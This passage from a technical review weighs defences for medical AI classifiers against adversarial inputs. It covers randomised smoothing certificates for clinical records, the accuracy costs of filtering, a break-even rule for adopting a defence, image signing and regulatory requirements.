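TabularBench and the foundation-model study both test defences that change the training or the context, and neither tests cleaning the patient's record. Simonetto and colleagues left out other kinds of defence on the grounds that adaptive attacks had broken them. That evidence comes largely from images, where a sanitiser has no equivalent of the blood pH equation or a national register to check against.

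None of these studies reports an adaptive test of binning, repair, re-imputation or autoencoder reconstruction on clinical records. Such a test would be fairly easy to run because the genetic stage of CAA requires only the system's output. An evaluator could place the sanitiser in front of the intensive-care models, let the search query the two together and count how many of the deaths the system still predicts. As with images, the test should also cover unaltered records, especially those with extreme but genuine values.

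## Randomised smoothing for tabular data

A certificate for clinical records would hold against every attack within its limits, so it wouldn't depend on the adaptive tests that record sanitisers still lack. But in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, every feature receives Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, and the size of an attack is its straight-line distance from the original input. This makes sense for pixels, which share one scale. In a clinical record kept in its original units, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 typically shifts a patient's age by about three months and a creatinine of 1 mg/dL by a quarter of its value.

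The same noise is less suited to categorical features. If a patient's sex is recorded as 0 or 1, the noise might turn a 1 into 0.83, which a model can round back to 1. Rounding recovers the true value in about 98% of noisy copies, so the noise hides very little. Swapping one diagnosis code for another is a change of ℓ2 length 1.41, and certifying that a prediction withstands it would take about 900 million unanimous votes at this noise level.

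One advantage of tables is that they have far fewer inputs than images. An attacker who spreads a change evenly over 20 fields can move each field by the radius divided by 4.5, while one who spreads it evenly over a 224 × 224 X-ray can move each pixel by only the radius divided by 224.

### Noise scaled to each numeric field

The simplest adaptation divides each numeric field by its standard deviation $s_i$ in the training data before adding the noise. If $\delta_i$ is the change to field $i$ in its original units, the prediction can't change as long as

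$$\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{\delta_i}{s_i}\right)^2}<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With noise of 0.25 standard deviations and $p=0.9$, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32 standard deviations. If creatinine has a standard deviation of 0.5 mg/dL, the certificate covers a change of up to 0.16 mg/dL. If age has a standard deviation of 15 years, it covers a change of up to 4.8 years. It doesn't cover both of these changes at once, because the limit applies to their combined Euclidean size. If both features change by the same number of standard deviations, the certificate covers changes of up to 0.11 mg/dL in creatinine and 3.4 years in age.

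The creatinine limit is about 14 µmol/L, roughly half the rise that is enough to diagnose acute kidney injury. A certificate of this size therefore protects against small falsifications while still allowing the model's prediction to change after a clinically important rise.

Scaling the noise in each field by its standard deviation is convenient but not always best. A few patients with kidney failure can inflate the standard deviation of creatinine, so noise that is trivial at 6 mg/dL may be large at 0.6. Adding the noise to the logarithm of the value makes it proportional to the value. The defender can also add more noise to fields that an attacker can easily change and none to fields that come from a trusted source. A field without noise keeps its full accuracy, but the certificate then does not cover changes to it.

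The defender has to fix these scales in advance. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) notes that when a method tunes the noise to each input, the certificate is generally valid only if the noise stays constant in the region around that input. Otherwise an attacker who alters the record also alters the noise.

### Randomly switching categories

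For categorical features, randomly switching values can replace Gaussian noise. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) keep each value with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise replace it with another possible value chosen uniformly at random. The certificate covers attacks that change up to a certain number of fields.

Suppose a yes-or-no field keeps its value in 80% of copies. If the true answer is "yes", 80% of copies show "yes". If an attacker changes it to "no", only 20% do. The worst possible model gives the top class all of its votes on "yes" copies first, because these become rarer after the attack. That uses 80 percentage points of the original vote but secures only 20 points of the new one. The rest of the vote, $p-0.8$, has to come from "no" copies, which become four times as common. The top class is therefore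 sure of a share of

$$0.2+4(p-0.8),$$

which exceeds one half when $p$ is above 0.875. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.969 for two altered fields and 0.992 for three.

Fields with many categories are harder to protect. With 1,000 possible diagnosis codes and $\alpha=0.8$, a copy of the true record almost never contains the attacker's chosen code, so certifying one change requires a $p$ of about 0.9999. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.4 reduces this to about 0.90, but the model receives a wrong code in 60% of copies.

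Most entries are zero when each code has the usual yes-or-no column, and this causes another problem. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) illustrate it in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* with a network of 2,810 scientific papers linked by citations. The average paper has six real links, but flipping just 1% of the possible links adds about 28 false ones per paper. Their smoothing method therefore uses separate probabilities for deleting a 1 and for adding one.

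The table shows both methods applied to a patient with 10 of 1,000 possible codes. The last three columns give the vote share that the top class needs.

| Noise on the codes | True codes left | False codes added | To certify one added code | One deleted code | One code swapped for another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip every entry with probability 0.01 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.99995 |
| Delete with probability 0.6, add with probability 0.001 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

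Separate probabilities make certification feasible, but the model has to predict from four of the patient's ten codes and one false code. This could work for a patient with several related heart diagnoses, though it would often fail when the patient's risk depends on a single code.

Bojchevski and colleagues' method also distinguishes additions from deletions. A hospital could certify against added codes if it is worried about inflated bills, or against deleted codes if it is worried about hidden conditions. The time needed to compute the certificate from the vote depends on the number of changes rather than the number of columns, so a long list of codes adds little work at that stage.

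### Randomly hiding fields

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide most of the input instead of adding noise to it. For a record with $d$ fields, their method keeps $k$ at random, hides the others and classifies what remains. It repeats this for many random selections and takes a vote. The method works the same way for numbers and categories, and the size of a change to a field makes no difference.

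An altered field can't affect a copy in which it is hidden. If the attacker alters $r$ fields, the only votes at risk are those from copies that keep at least one of them. Their share is

$$\Delta=1-\binom{d-r}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k},$$

where $\binom{d}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ fields from $d$. The prediction is safe if $p-\Delta$ is above one half.

Suppose a record has 20 fields and the system keeps 4 at random in each copy. A single altered field appears in 20% of copies, so the top class needs more than 70% of the vote. If two fields are altered, both are hidden in 63% of copies (16/20 × 15/19). The attacker could change the other 37% of votes, so the threshold rises to about 87%. If three are altered, all of them are hidden in only 49% of copies. The attacker could then change 51% of the votes, so even a unanimous vote can't be certified.

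| Share of the vote needed, 20 fields | One altered | Two altered | Three altered | Four altered | Five altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 2 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Keep 4 | 0.70 | 0.87 | – | – | – |
| Keep 8 | 0.90 | – | – | – | – |

Keeping fewer fields protects against more changes but gives the model less information. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi's smoothed classifier was about 97% accurate when it kept 45 of 784 pixels, and the median image was certified against changes to any 8 pixels. When it kept 5 pixels, accuracy fell to about 32%. Neighbouring pixels in a digit largely repeat one another, so hiding most of them reduces accuracy only slightly. A record with 20 fields may have much less repetition.

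Short records make it possible to count the vote exactly. There are only 4,845 ways to choose 4 fields from 20, so a computer can classify every combination instead of a random sample. This removes sampling error and the small chance of a false certificate that comes with it.

Levine and Feizi report larger certificates from hiding values than Lee and colleagues get from randomly switching them, with medians of 8 pixels against 4 on digits and 16 against 1 on ImageNet. A likely reason is that the input marks which values are hidden but not which ones have been switched. A hidden value must be distinguishable from a zero, so Levine and Feizi enter each value $v$ between 0 and 1 as the pair $(v, 1-v)$ and a hidden value as $(0, 0)$.

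### Changes to numbers and categories together

A hospital might add scaled noise to the numeric fields and randomly switch the categories. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that separate certificates for the two groups don't, in general, guarantee robustness when both are changed at once, because each kind of change can reduce the same majority of votes.

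The joint certificate finds the worst possible model for changes to categories and numbers together. For each noisy copy of a record, it multiplies two ratios: how much more likely the attack makes the copy's categories, and how much more likely it makes the copy's numbers. The worst model votes for the top class on the copies with the lowest products. Separate thresholds for the two ratios give the wrong answer, because a copy with a high category ratio can still get a vote for the top class if its number ratio is low enough.

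Suppose the noise on numeric fields is 0.25 standard deviations, yes-or-no fields keep their value in 80% of copies, and $p=0.95$. If only the numeric fields change, the certified radius is 0.41 standard deviations. The prediction is also certified if only one yes-or-no field changes. If that field and the numeric fields both change, Delattre and colleagues' formula gives a radius of about 0.25 standard deviations for the numeric fields.

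Most of the paper's experiments concern images paired with text, but it also reports what it calls a sanity check on census data, in which a linear model predicted people's incomes. More than 30% of predictions were correct and certified at a radius of 1.9 when no categories were altered, but none could be certified beyond 0.75 when two were altered.

### Exact certificates for decision stumps

Smoothing some tree models doesn't require random samples. A decision stump is a tree with a single question, such as whether creatinine is above 1.5 mg/dL, and a score for each answer. A stump ensemble averages the scores of many stumps. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate the vote share of such an ensemble exactly.

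If a patient's creatinine is 1.2 mg/dL and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, a stump that tests whether creatinine exceeds 1.5 has a 16% chance of outputting "yes". Two other stumps, on different fields, output "yes" with probabilities of 90% and 80%, and the ensemble predicts high risk when at least two of the three output "yes". The noise in each field is independent, so the probabilities multiply. Summing over the four combinations with at least two "yes" outputs gives a vote share of 76%, and so a radius of $0.71\sigma$.

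Listing every combination would take too long for hundreds of stumps. Horváth and colleagues group the stumps by field, because stumps that use the same field depend on the same noise. They then go through the fields one at a time, updating a table of the probability of each possible total score. To keep the table small, they round each stump's score to one of about 100 levels.

The exact calculation removes the limit that sampling places on the radius. On a task that separates handwritten 1s from 5s, with $\sigma=0.5$, sampling 100,000 copies certified no images at a radius of 2.0. The exact calculation correctly certified 65.3% of the images, taking less than a thousandth of a second for each.

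This method handles categorical fields without adding noise. For each field, it calculates how far the worst possible value could move the total score, then assumes that the attacker changes the fields with the largest effects. This is straightforward because each field contributes to the total separately.

That separation also limits what the model can learn. A stump ensemble can't represent the fact that a drug is dangerous only for patients with poor kidney function, because that risk depends on two fields together. Horváth and colleagues can extend the calculation to a single larger tree, but not to arbitrary ensembles of trees, which rules out standard random forests and XGBoost. They consider this unimportant in practice because tree ensembles are much more fragile than stump ensembles, but it may matter to hospitals that already use XGBoost.

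### Results on medical datasets

Horváth and colleagues tested their method on three medical datasets. Two, on breast cancer and diabetes, have only numeric fields, scaled from 0 to 1. On the breast cancer data, their best stump ensemble classified every clean test record correctly and had 82.5% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.7. That radius covers a shift of nearly 70% of the range in any one field. An earlier method for stump ensembles reached 91.2% clean accuracy and 60.6% certified accuracy.

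On the diabetes data, clean accuracy was 79.9% and certified accuracy was 71.4% at a radius of only 0.05. If glucose ranged from 0 to 200 mg/dL in the data, this radius would cover a glucose change of up to 10 mg/dL, provided no other feature changed. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of 137 breast cancer records and 154 diabetes records, so a difference of a few points may reflect only a handful of patients.

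The ensembles' training must also account for the noise. With $\sigma=1$ on the breast cancer data, a smoothed ensemble trained without noise was 26.3% accurate on clean records, compared with 100% for one whose training accounted for it.

The third dataset concerns mammography, and the task is to predict whether a patient needs a breast biopsy. It has three numeric fields and two categorical ones. The table gives balanced certified accuracy, which is the average of the certified accuracies for the two classes. Changes to numeric fields are measured in standard deviations.

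| Mammography, balanced certified accuracy | No numeric change | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No category altered | 78.1% | 76.4% | 51.1% | 48.4% |
| One category altered | 46.7% | 36.5% | 11.3% | 7.7% |
| Both categories altered | 12.8% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.4% |

One altered category does more damage than a numeric change of half a standard deviation. A model that used only the two categories did about as well on clean records, at 79.0%, but its accuracy fell to 30.8% when one of them changed. The numeric fields therefore improved robustness but not clean accuracy. Horváth and colleagues also limited how strongly any category could affect the score. Removing that limit slightly improved clean accuracy but made the worst case much worse.

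This is thin evidence for clinical use. The three datasets are small public benchmarks, and none resembles a hospital record with hundreds of codes and repeated measurements. There is even less medical evidence for the other methods. Lee and colleagues tested images and molecules, Levine and Feizi tested images, and Bojchevski and colleagues concentrated on networks. Their proofs also apply to records, but don't show how accurate a clinical model would be with noise added to its inputs.

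### Linked, impossible and missing values

Laboratory values are often correlated. Haemoglobin and haematocrit both measure the blood's capacity to carry oxygen, and a correlation of 0.95 between them would be plausible. Independent noise weakens this correlation and produces unusual pairs of values. The defender can use correlated noise instead, but that changes the shape of the certified region. With noise of 0.25 standard deviations and $p=0.9$, the certificate would still cover a rise of nearly 0.32 standard deviations in both values together, but a change of only 0.10 in one value alone. A consistency check could complement smoothing by catching some of the larger changes to a single value.

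Pfrommer and colleagues propose another approach, which they tested only on images. They project the input onto the main patterns of variation in the training data and add noise only there. Changes that the projection discards can't affect the prediction, however large they are. But the projection may also discard information needed for the diagnosis. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure usually rise together, so a projection might keep their common level and discard the gap between them, even though a wide gap can be a sign of a leaking heart valve.

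Noise can also produce patients who couldn't exist. If the noise on age has a standard deviation of 3.75 years, about 30% of the copies of a two-year-old have a negative age. Randomly switching categorical values can produce a male patient recorded as pregnant. The theorem doesn't require realistic copies, but the model may respond unpredictably to unrealistic ones. The defender can safely add a fixed repair step after the noise, just as denoised smoothing adds a denoiser. Discarding impossible copies and drawing new ones isn't safe with the standard formula, because the noise would no longer have the distribution that the proof assumes.

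If a system fills in missing values before adding noise, one false creatinine value may change several of the estimates, and the total change may exceed the certified radius. Filling them in after adding noise avoids this. An attacker could also delete a value, which a Gaussian radius doesn't cover. To cover deletions, the defender would have to treat whether a value is missing as another categorical feature that the attacker can change.

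Random hiding handles deleted values better, because the model has already learned to work with incomplete records and each deletion counts as one altered field. The system must still choose which fields to keep from all 20, including the empty ones. If it chose only from the recorded fields, an attacker could make a false value more likely to be kept by deleting others.

### One decisive field

Random hiding can fail badly when one field decides the diagnosis. Suppose a patient has a potassium of 6.8 mmol/L, which is an emergency, and 19 normal values. With 4 of 20 fields kept, potassium is hidden in 80% of copies, and a well-trained model will classify those copies as normal. The smoothed model then misses the emergency. The vote share for "normal" is at least 0.80, which exceeds the 0.70 threshold, so the wrong answer is also certified as robust to a change in any one field.

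More training can't solve this problem because, as with the microcalcifications, if a certificate covers a change that changes the correct answer, the model must give the same answer before and after it, and one of those answers is wrong.

Scaled noise suits this patient better. If potassium has a standard deviation of 0.6 mmol/L, a rise from 4.2 to 6.8 is 4.3 standard deviations, far beyond a radius of 0.32, so the model can still respond to it. The hospital could also keep potassium visible in every copy and hide only some of the other 19 fields. The certificate would then cover only those 19, and the hospital would have to protect potassium another way, such as with a direct link from the laboratory's analyser.

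## What the defences cost patients and when the cost is worth paying

Filtering and randomised smoothing act on every patient's scan, including scans nobody has altered. Their clinical effect is how they change the number of missed cases, false alarms and cases deferred to a doctor, and the length of delays. Most experiments so far report accuracy, which counts missed cases and false alarms together and doesn't measure deferral or delay.

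### Equal accuracy, different harm

Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, degraded wrist X-rays in several ways and ran a model on them to detect fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone. Blurring and JPEG compression are common sanitisers, and randomised smoothing adds noise, although the study wasn't a test of defences. The counts in the table follow from the precision and recall they report for 640 X-rays, 295 of which showed a fracture.

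| Scaphoid model | Accuracy | Missed fractures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 92.0% | 26 | 25 |
| Blurring (σ = 1.5) | 80.8% | 22 | 101 |
| Grey noise, standard deviation 3 | 86.9% | 36 | 48 |
| JPEG, strength 50 | 86.9% | 54 | 30 |

Noise and JPEG compression gave the same accuracy, but the model missed 18 more fractures with JPEG than with noise. Blurring gave the lowest accuracy and the fewest missed fractures. A clinic that considers one missed fracture worse than 19 false alarms would count blurring as an improvement. The clinic could probably get a similar result, without losing image detail, by lowering the score at which the model reports a fracture.

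Accuracy also depends on the share of patients who have the condition. In this test set, 46% of the X-rays showed a fracture. If only 10% did, the same error rates would give 93% accuracy on the original images and 90% after JPEG compression. Accuracy would fall only slightly, even though the model would miss 18 of every 100 fractures instead of 9.

### Small lesions and rare classes

Kohzai, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Irreversible Compression on the Pulmonary Nodule Detection Rate*, tested commercial nodule-detection software on chest X-rays from 335 patients who had surgery for a lung nodule. The software found the nodule in 188 patients on the original images, 184 after compression to a tenth of the file size, and 175 after compression to a fiftieth. Only the stronger compression made a statistically significant difference. It reduced the number of malignant nodules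 found from 167 to 154, while the number of benign ones stayed at 21. False positives fell from 13% to 10%, which would partly hide the loss in any combined score.

The software found only 8 of the 46 ground-glass nodules, which look like a faint haze, before compression and 7 afterwards. It detected too few to show whether compression removes faint nodules more often than solid ones. A filter will appear to do these patients no harm if the model already misses their nodules.

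Results on pathology slides are mixed. Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021), in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*, blurred 50,000 small image patches of prostate cancer by amounts that pathologists still found tolerable. The model missed 372 patches at the weakest setting and 2,476, or 5%, at the next. It had classified all the selected patches correctly before blurring, so blurring could add errors but not remove any. JPEG compression did little harm until it became severe. *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* reports a similar result for breast cancer in lymph nodes. Compressing the slides from 33% to 4% of their original size lowered AUC only from 0.81 to 0.79, though stronger compression caused a steep drop. That AUC was calculated per pixel, so large tumours dominate it and it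 could stay high even if the model missed small ones.

The closest evidence on microcalcifications comes from radiologists, not models. In *How does image quality affect radiologists' perceived ability for image interpretation*, radiologists judged that lower resolution and extra noise interfered more with reading calcifications than with reading soft tissue. A model may rely on different features, but neither a model nor a radiologist can use a speck that is no longer in the image.

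Noise can also reduce accuracy to zero for whole classes. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noisy images, as a hospital might do with a finished product. Before smoothing, accuracy ranged from 78% to 96% across the ten classes. With σ = 0.5, the best class had 98% accuracy and more than three-quarters of the classes had 0%. If a medical model behaved like this and its best class was "healthy", average accuracy could stay high in a clinic where most people are healthy. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls the gap between classes a "serious fairness issue" that needs fixing before smoothing is fully usable in practice.

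These results are for classes of photographs, so they don't establish that smoothing harms patients of a particular age, sex or skin colour. It plausibly could if a group has few training images and the model's predictions for that group are already less confident. A hospital can check by comparing how many cases the model misses in each group with the defence on and off.

### Deferral, confidence and delay

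Deferring doubtful cases to doctors can turn a less accurate model into a safer system, if the doctors have time to review them. MedRDF, which takes a vote over noisy and filtered copies of an image, flags the diagnosis for review when the vote is close. Xu and colleagues found that it flagged 13.4% of untampered chest X-rays when used with a network called AG-Sononet-16.

Out of 1,000 such X-rays, the AG-Sononet-16 version would flag 134 for a doctor to review. It would have misdiagnosed 110 of those, and it would also misdiagnose 20 that it didn't flag. The same network without the defence would make 66 errors. If doctors corrected every flagged mistake, the defended system would make 20 errors, but if nobody had time to review the flagged cases, it would make 130, about twice as many as the undefended network. The undefended network could also flag its doubtful cases, so some of any improvement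 would come from the doctors' review rather than the defence.

A 90% vote share means that the model gave the same diagnosis for 90% of the noisy copies of a patient's data, and a different noise level would give a different share for the same patient. Doctors shouldn't read the share as the chance that the diagnosis is right. To use it that way, a hospital would have to calibrate it against known diagnoses, so that 90% of the diagnoses made with 90% confidence were correct, and repeat the work whenever it changed the filter or the noise.

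Computing time matters less than the wait for a doctor, unless the defence votes over a very large number of copies of each X-ray. Raising MedRDF's number of copies from 10,000 to 100,000 increased the time per X-ray to 87.6 seconds without improving accuracy under attack. At that rate, one machine would need 12 hours to process 500 X-rays, instead of about half an hour.

### The break-even rule

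Suppose a defence loses $c$ percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs and gains $g$ points on attacked ones. If a share $a$ of all inputs is adversarial, the defence reduces the total number of errors only when

$$a\,g>(1-a)\,c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad a>\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

On chest X-rays with ResNet-18, the MedRDF version with salt-and-pepper noise and a median filter lost 3.2 points of accuracy on clean images and gained 89.6 under 100-step PGD. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than 3.2/(3.2 + 89.6), or about 3.4%, of the images are adversarial. For a hospital that reads 100,000 X-rays a year, that is about 3,400 attacked images. With no attacks, the defence would add about 3,200 wrong diagnoses a year.

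The gain of 89.6 points was measured against a static attack, so the last column of the table shows the break-even share for a hypothetical gain of only 10 points against an adaptive attack.

| MedRDF, break-even share | Clean loss | Static gain | Break-even, static gain | Break-even, gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 1.0 | 91.2 | 1.1% | 9% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-18 | 3.2 | 89.6 | 3.4% | 24% |
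| Chest X-rays, AG-Sononet-16 | 6.4 | 88.6 | 6.7% | 39% |
| Skin photographs, ResNet-18 | 5.1 | 64.1 | 7.4% | 34% |

When attacks are rare, whether a defence is worth using depends almost entirely on how much accuracy it loses on clean images. That loss is hard to measure because 3.2 points on a test set of about 390 X-rays is only about a dozen images. The true break-even point, the share of images that must be attacked before the defence is worthwhile, could therefore easily be half or double the calculated one.

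The rule can also compare two defences. With ResNet-18, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did better than MedRDF on clean X-rays and worse under PGD. Even if its static result held up, MedRDF would make fewer errors than adversarial training only if attackers had altered more than 14% of the X-rays.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule counts every error equally. In the scaphoid tests, noise and JPEG compression each lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, so the rule treats them alike. But JPEG added 28 missed fractures and 5 false alarms, while noise added 10 missed fractures and 23 false alarms. If one missed fracture does as much harm as ten false alarms, JPEG did 2.3 times as much harm as noise. The rule can account for this if $c$ is the average harm added per clean patient and $g$ is the average harm prevented per attacked patient, but someone then has to decide how much harm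 each type of error does.

Attackers also choose their cases, whereas researchers measure $g$ on ordinary test images. A dishonest dermatologist with a copy of the insurer's system could perturb fifty photographs, see which ones get past the defence, and submit only those. The defence might stop 80% of attacks in a test and none of the ones he submits. He could also limit himself to the borderline cases that Finlayson and colleagues warn about.

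The benefit of a defence also depends on what the attacker knows. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine transferred attacks, which are built on a substitute model and then used against the target, across 181 models trained on everyday photographs. Against defended models, attacks built on a defended substitute did more damage than attacks built on an undefended one, by at least 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and about 1.7 on ImageNet. Against undefended models, attacks built on an undefended substitute worked far better. An attacker therefore benefits just from learning whether a defence exists. A hospital could keep that secret from outsiders, but its doctors need to know if a filter is altering the images they rely on.

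A defence may also deter attacks. The rule leaves out this benefit because $a$ includes only attacks that happen. It can therefore undervalue a defence that fraudsters believe is effective, even if it doesn't work very well.

### How likely are attacks?

Anand, Krithivasan and Roy (2024) argue in *RoMIA* that adversarial attacks may be much less of a concern in medicine than elsewhere, because of regulation and the safeguards around medical data. Fraudsters also have easier methods that require no knowledge of neural networks. Finlayson and colleagues cite a finding that some American physicians bill for the highest allowable amount more than 90% of the time. If one scan in 10,000 is attacked, every MedRDF version in the table above does far more harm than good.

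The case for expecting attacks rests on money and on how slowly hospitals change their software. Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval, which is a strong motive to alter a few trial images. *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning System* highlights insurance fraud in which someone alters a healthy person's scan to look like COVID-19. Waiting for the first confirmed attack could also be risky, because a hospital that is slow to change its software can't add a defence quickly. As recently as 2013, most American hospitals recorded diagnoses with a coding system published in 1978, although its replacement had come out in 1990.

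Applying the break-even rule requires knowing how often images are attacked, not just whether someone has a motive to attack them. The source of the images is probably the most useful guide. Among scans that a hospital takes and reads itself, the attacked share may be close to zero. An insurer, however, receives images from people whose income depends on the model's output. If one dermatology practice in twenty perturbed 80% of its photographs, 4% of the insurer's images would be adversarial, which is above the break-even share for two of the three chest X-ray models. The case for a defence is therefore much stronger in a claims department than in an emergency room.

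### Benefits without an attacker

Phones, screens and file conversion degrade medical images every day. When Lin and colleagues ran their fracture model on screenshots of the X-rays, its accuracy fell from 92.0% to between 78.1% and 86.3%, depending on the viewing software and resolution. A defence that helped with such images would be useful even if nobody attacked the model.

*RoMIA* is a method for making chest X-ray models more robust to this kind of noise. Anand and colleagues first train the model on images with added glare, screen patterns and tilt. They then fine-tune it on 500 X-rays from another source, mixed with the original ones. Finally, they filter each image before it reaches the model, using the same cosine transform as JPEG to remove the finest patterns. They set the filter as strong as possible without lowering AUC on clean images by more than 0.005.

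*RoMIA* tested six networks on smartphone photographs of X-rays. With ordinary training, the networks' AUC was 10 to 14% lower on the photographs than on the original files. The paper's method, which combines a filter with two steps that change the model's weights, raised AUC on the photographs by 3 to 5% and reduced misclassifications by an average of 22.6%. The filter helped when used alone, but the full improvement needed all three steps. A hospital with a finished product could add only the filter.

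The filter reduced AUC only slightly on clean images, but the five conditions tested, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, mostly involve large areas of the image. A limit on lost AUC for those conditions wouldn't protect a patient with a small nodule. Anand and colleagues also chose the types of training noise that worked best on phone photographs, so the gains may be smaller for other kinds of degradation.

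Their results make a good case for preparing models for the images clinics actually send. A hospital whose main problem is phone photographs should test on them. The results only weakly support using the tested defences against attackers, because glare and tilt are very different from a perturbation computed to mislead the network.

### Protecting the image before it reaches the model

A hospital can also try to stop people from altering scans unnoticed. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that imaging devices store a hash of each image, a short code computed from the whole file, as soon as they take it. If anyone later changes a single pixel by one grey level, the image no longer matches its hash. An attacker who can replace the stored hash can still hide the change, so it is safer for the device to sign the hash with a secret key.

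This detects edits of any size or shape, including the broad, smooth changes that filters let through. Unlike filtering, it also leaves the pixels unchanged, so the accuracy component of $c$ is zero. It would also catch the dermatologist who edits photographs after taking them, as long as he can't extract the key from his camera.

Instead, some patients' cases are deferred. Routine compression, cropping or format conversion changes the file and breaks the match. If this happened to one genuine scan in 200, a hospital with 100,000 scans a year would have 500 false alarms to investigate. It could avoid most of them by checking the original file before any processing, then doing all the processing on a system it trusts.

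A digital signature can't protect against a patterned sticker on the lens or a lie on a questionnaire. It also requires companies to cooperate. Finlayson and colleagues found that five vendors held about half of the American market for health-record systems and hundreds shared the rest, with no common way to authenticate data. They thought checking images at every stage would be extremely costly, but that hospitals should still strongly consider it wherever there is an incentive to attack.

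Fenaux and colleagues argue that access control can prevent white-box attacks by keeping the weights secret and largely stop query-based attacks by limiting the number of queries. Neither measure stops transferred attacks. Query limits also work less well against employees who can send scans to the model as part of their job. For scans that stay inside one hospital, signing and access control should still come before any filter that reduces accuracy, because they address the same attackers with less harm to ordinary patients.

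### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples, the article's term for inputs designed to make a model err. The EU has since postponed these duties for medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices lists such inputs among the threats manufacturers should consider. NIST AI 100-2 (2025), from the American standards institute, is a voluntary guide to types of attack and defence.

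None of the three sets a minimum robust accuracy or certified radius, so manufacturers have to justify their own balance between robustness and clean accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues wanted that trade-off measured and stated openly because it is an ethical choice as well as a technical one. Anand and colleagues want robustness tests to be standard in regulatory review, and Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues suggest stress tests with artificial image faults during clinical validation.
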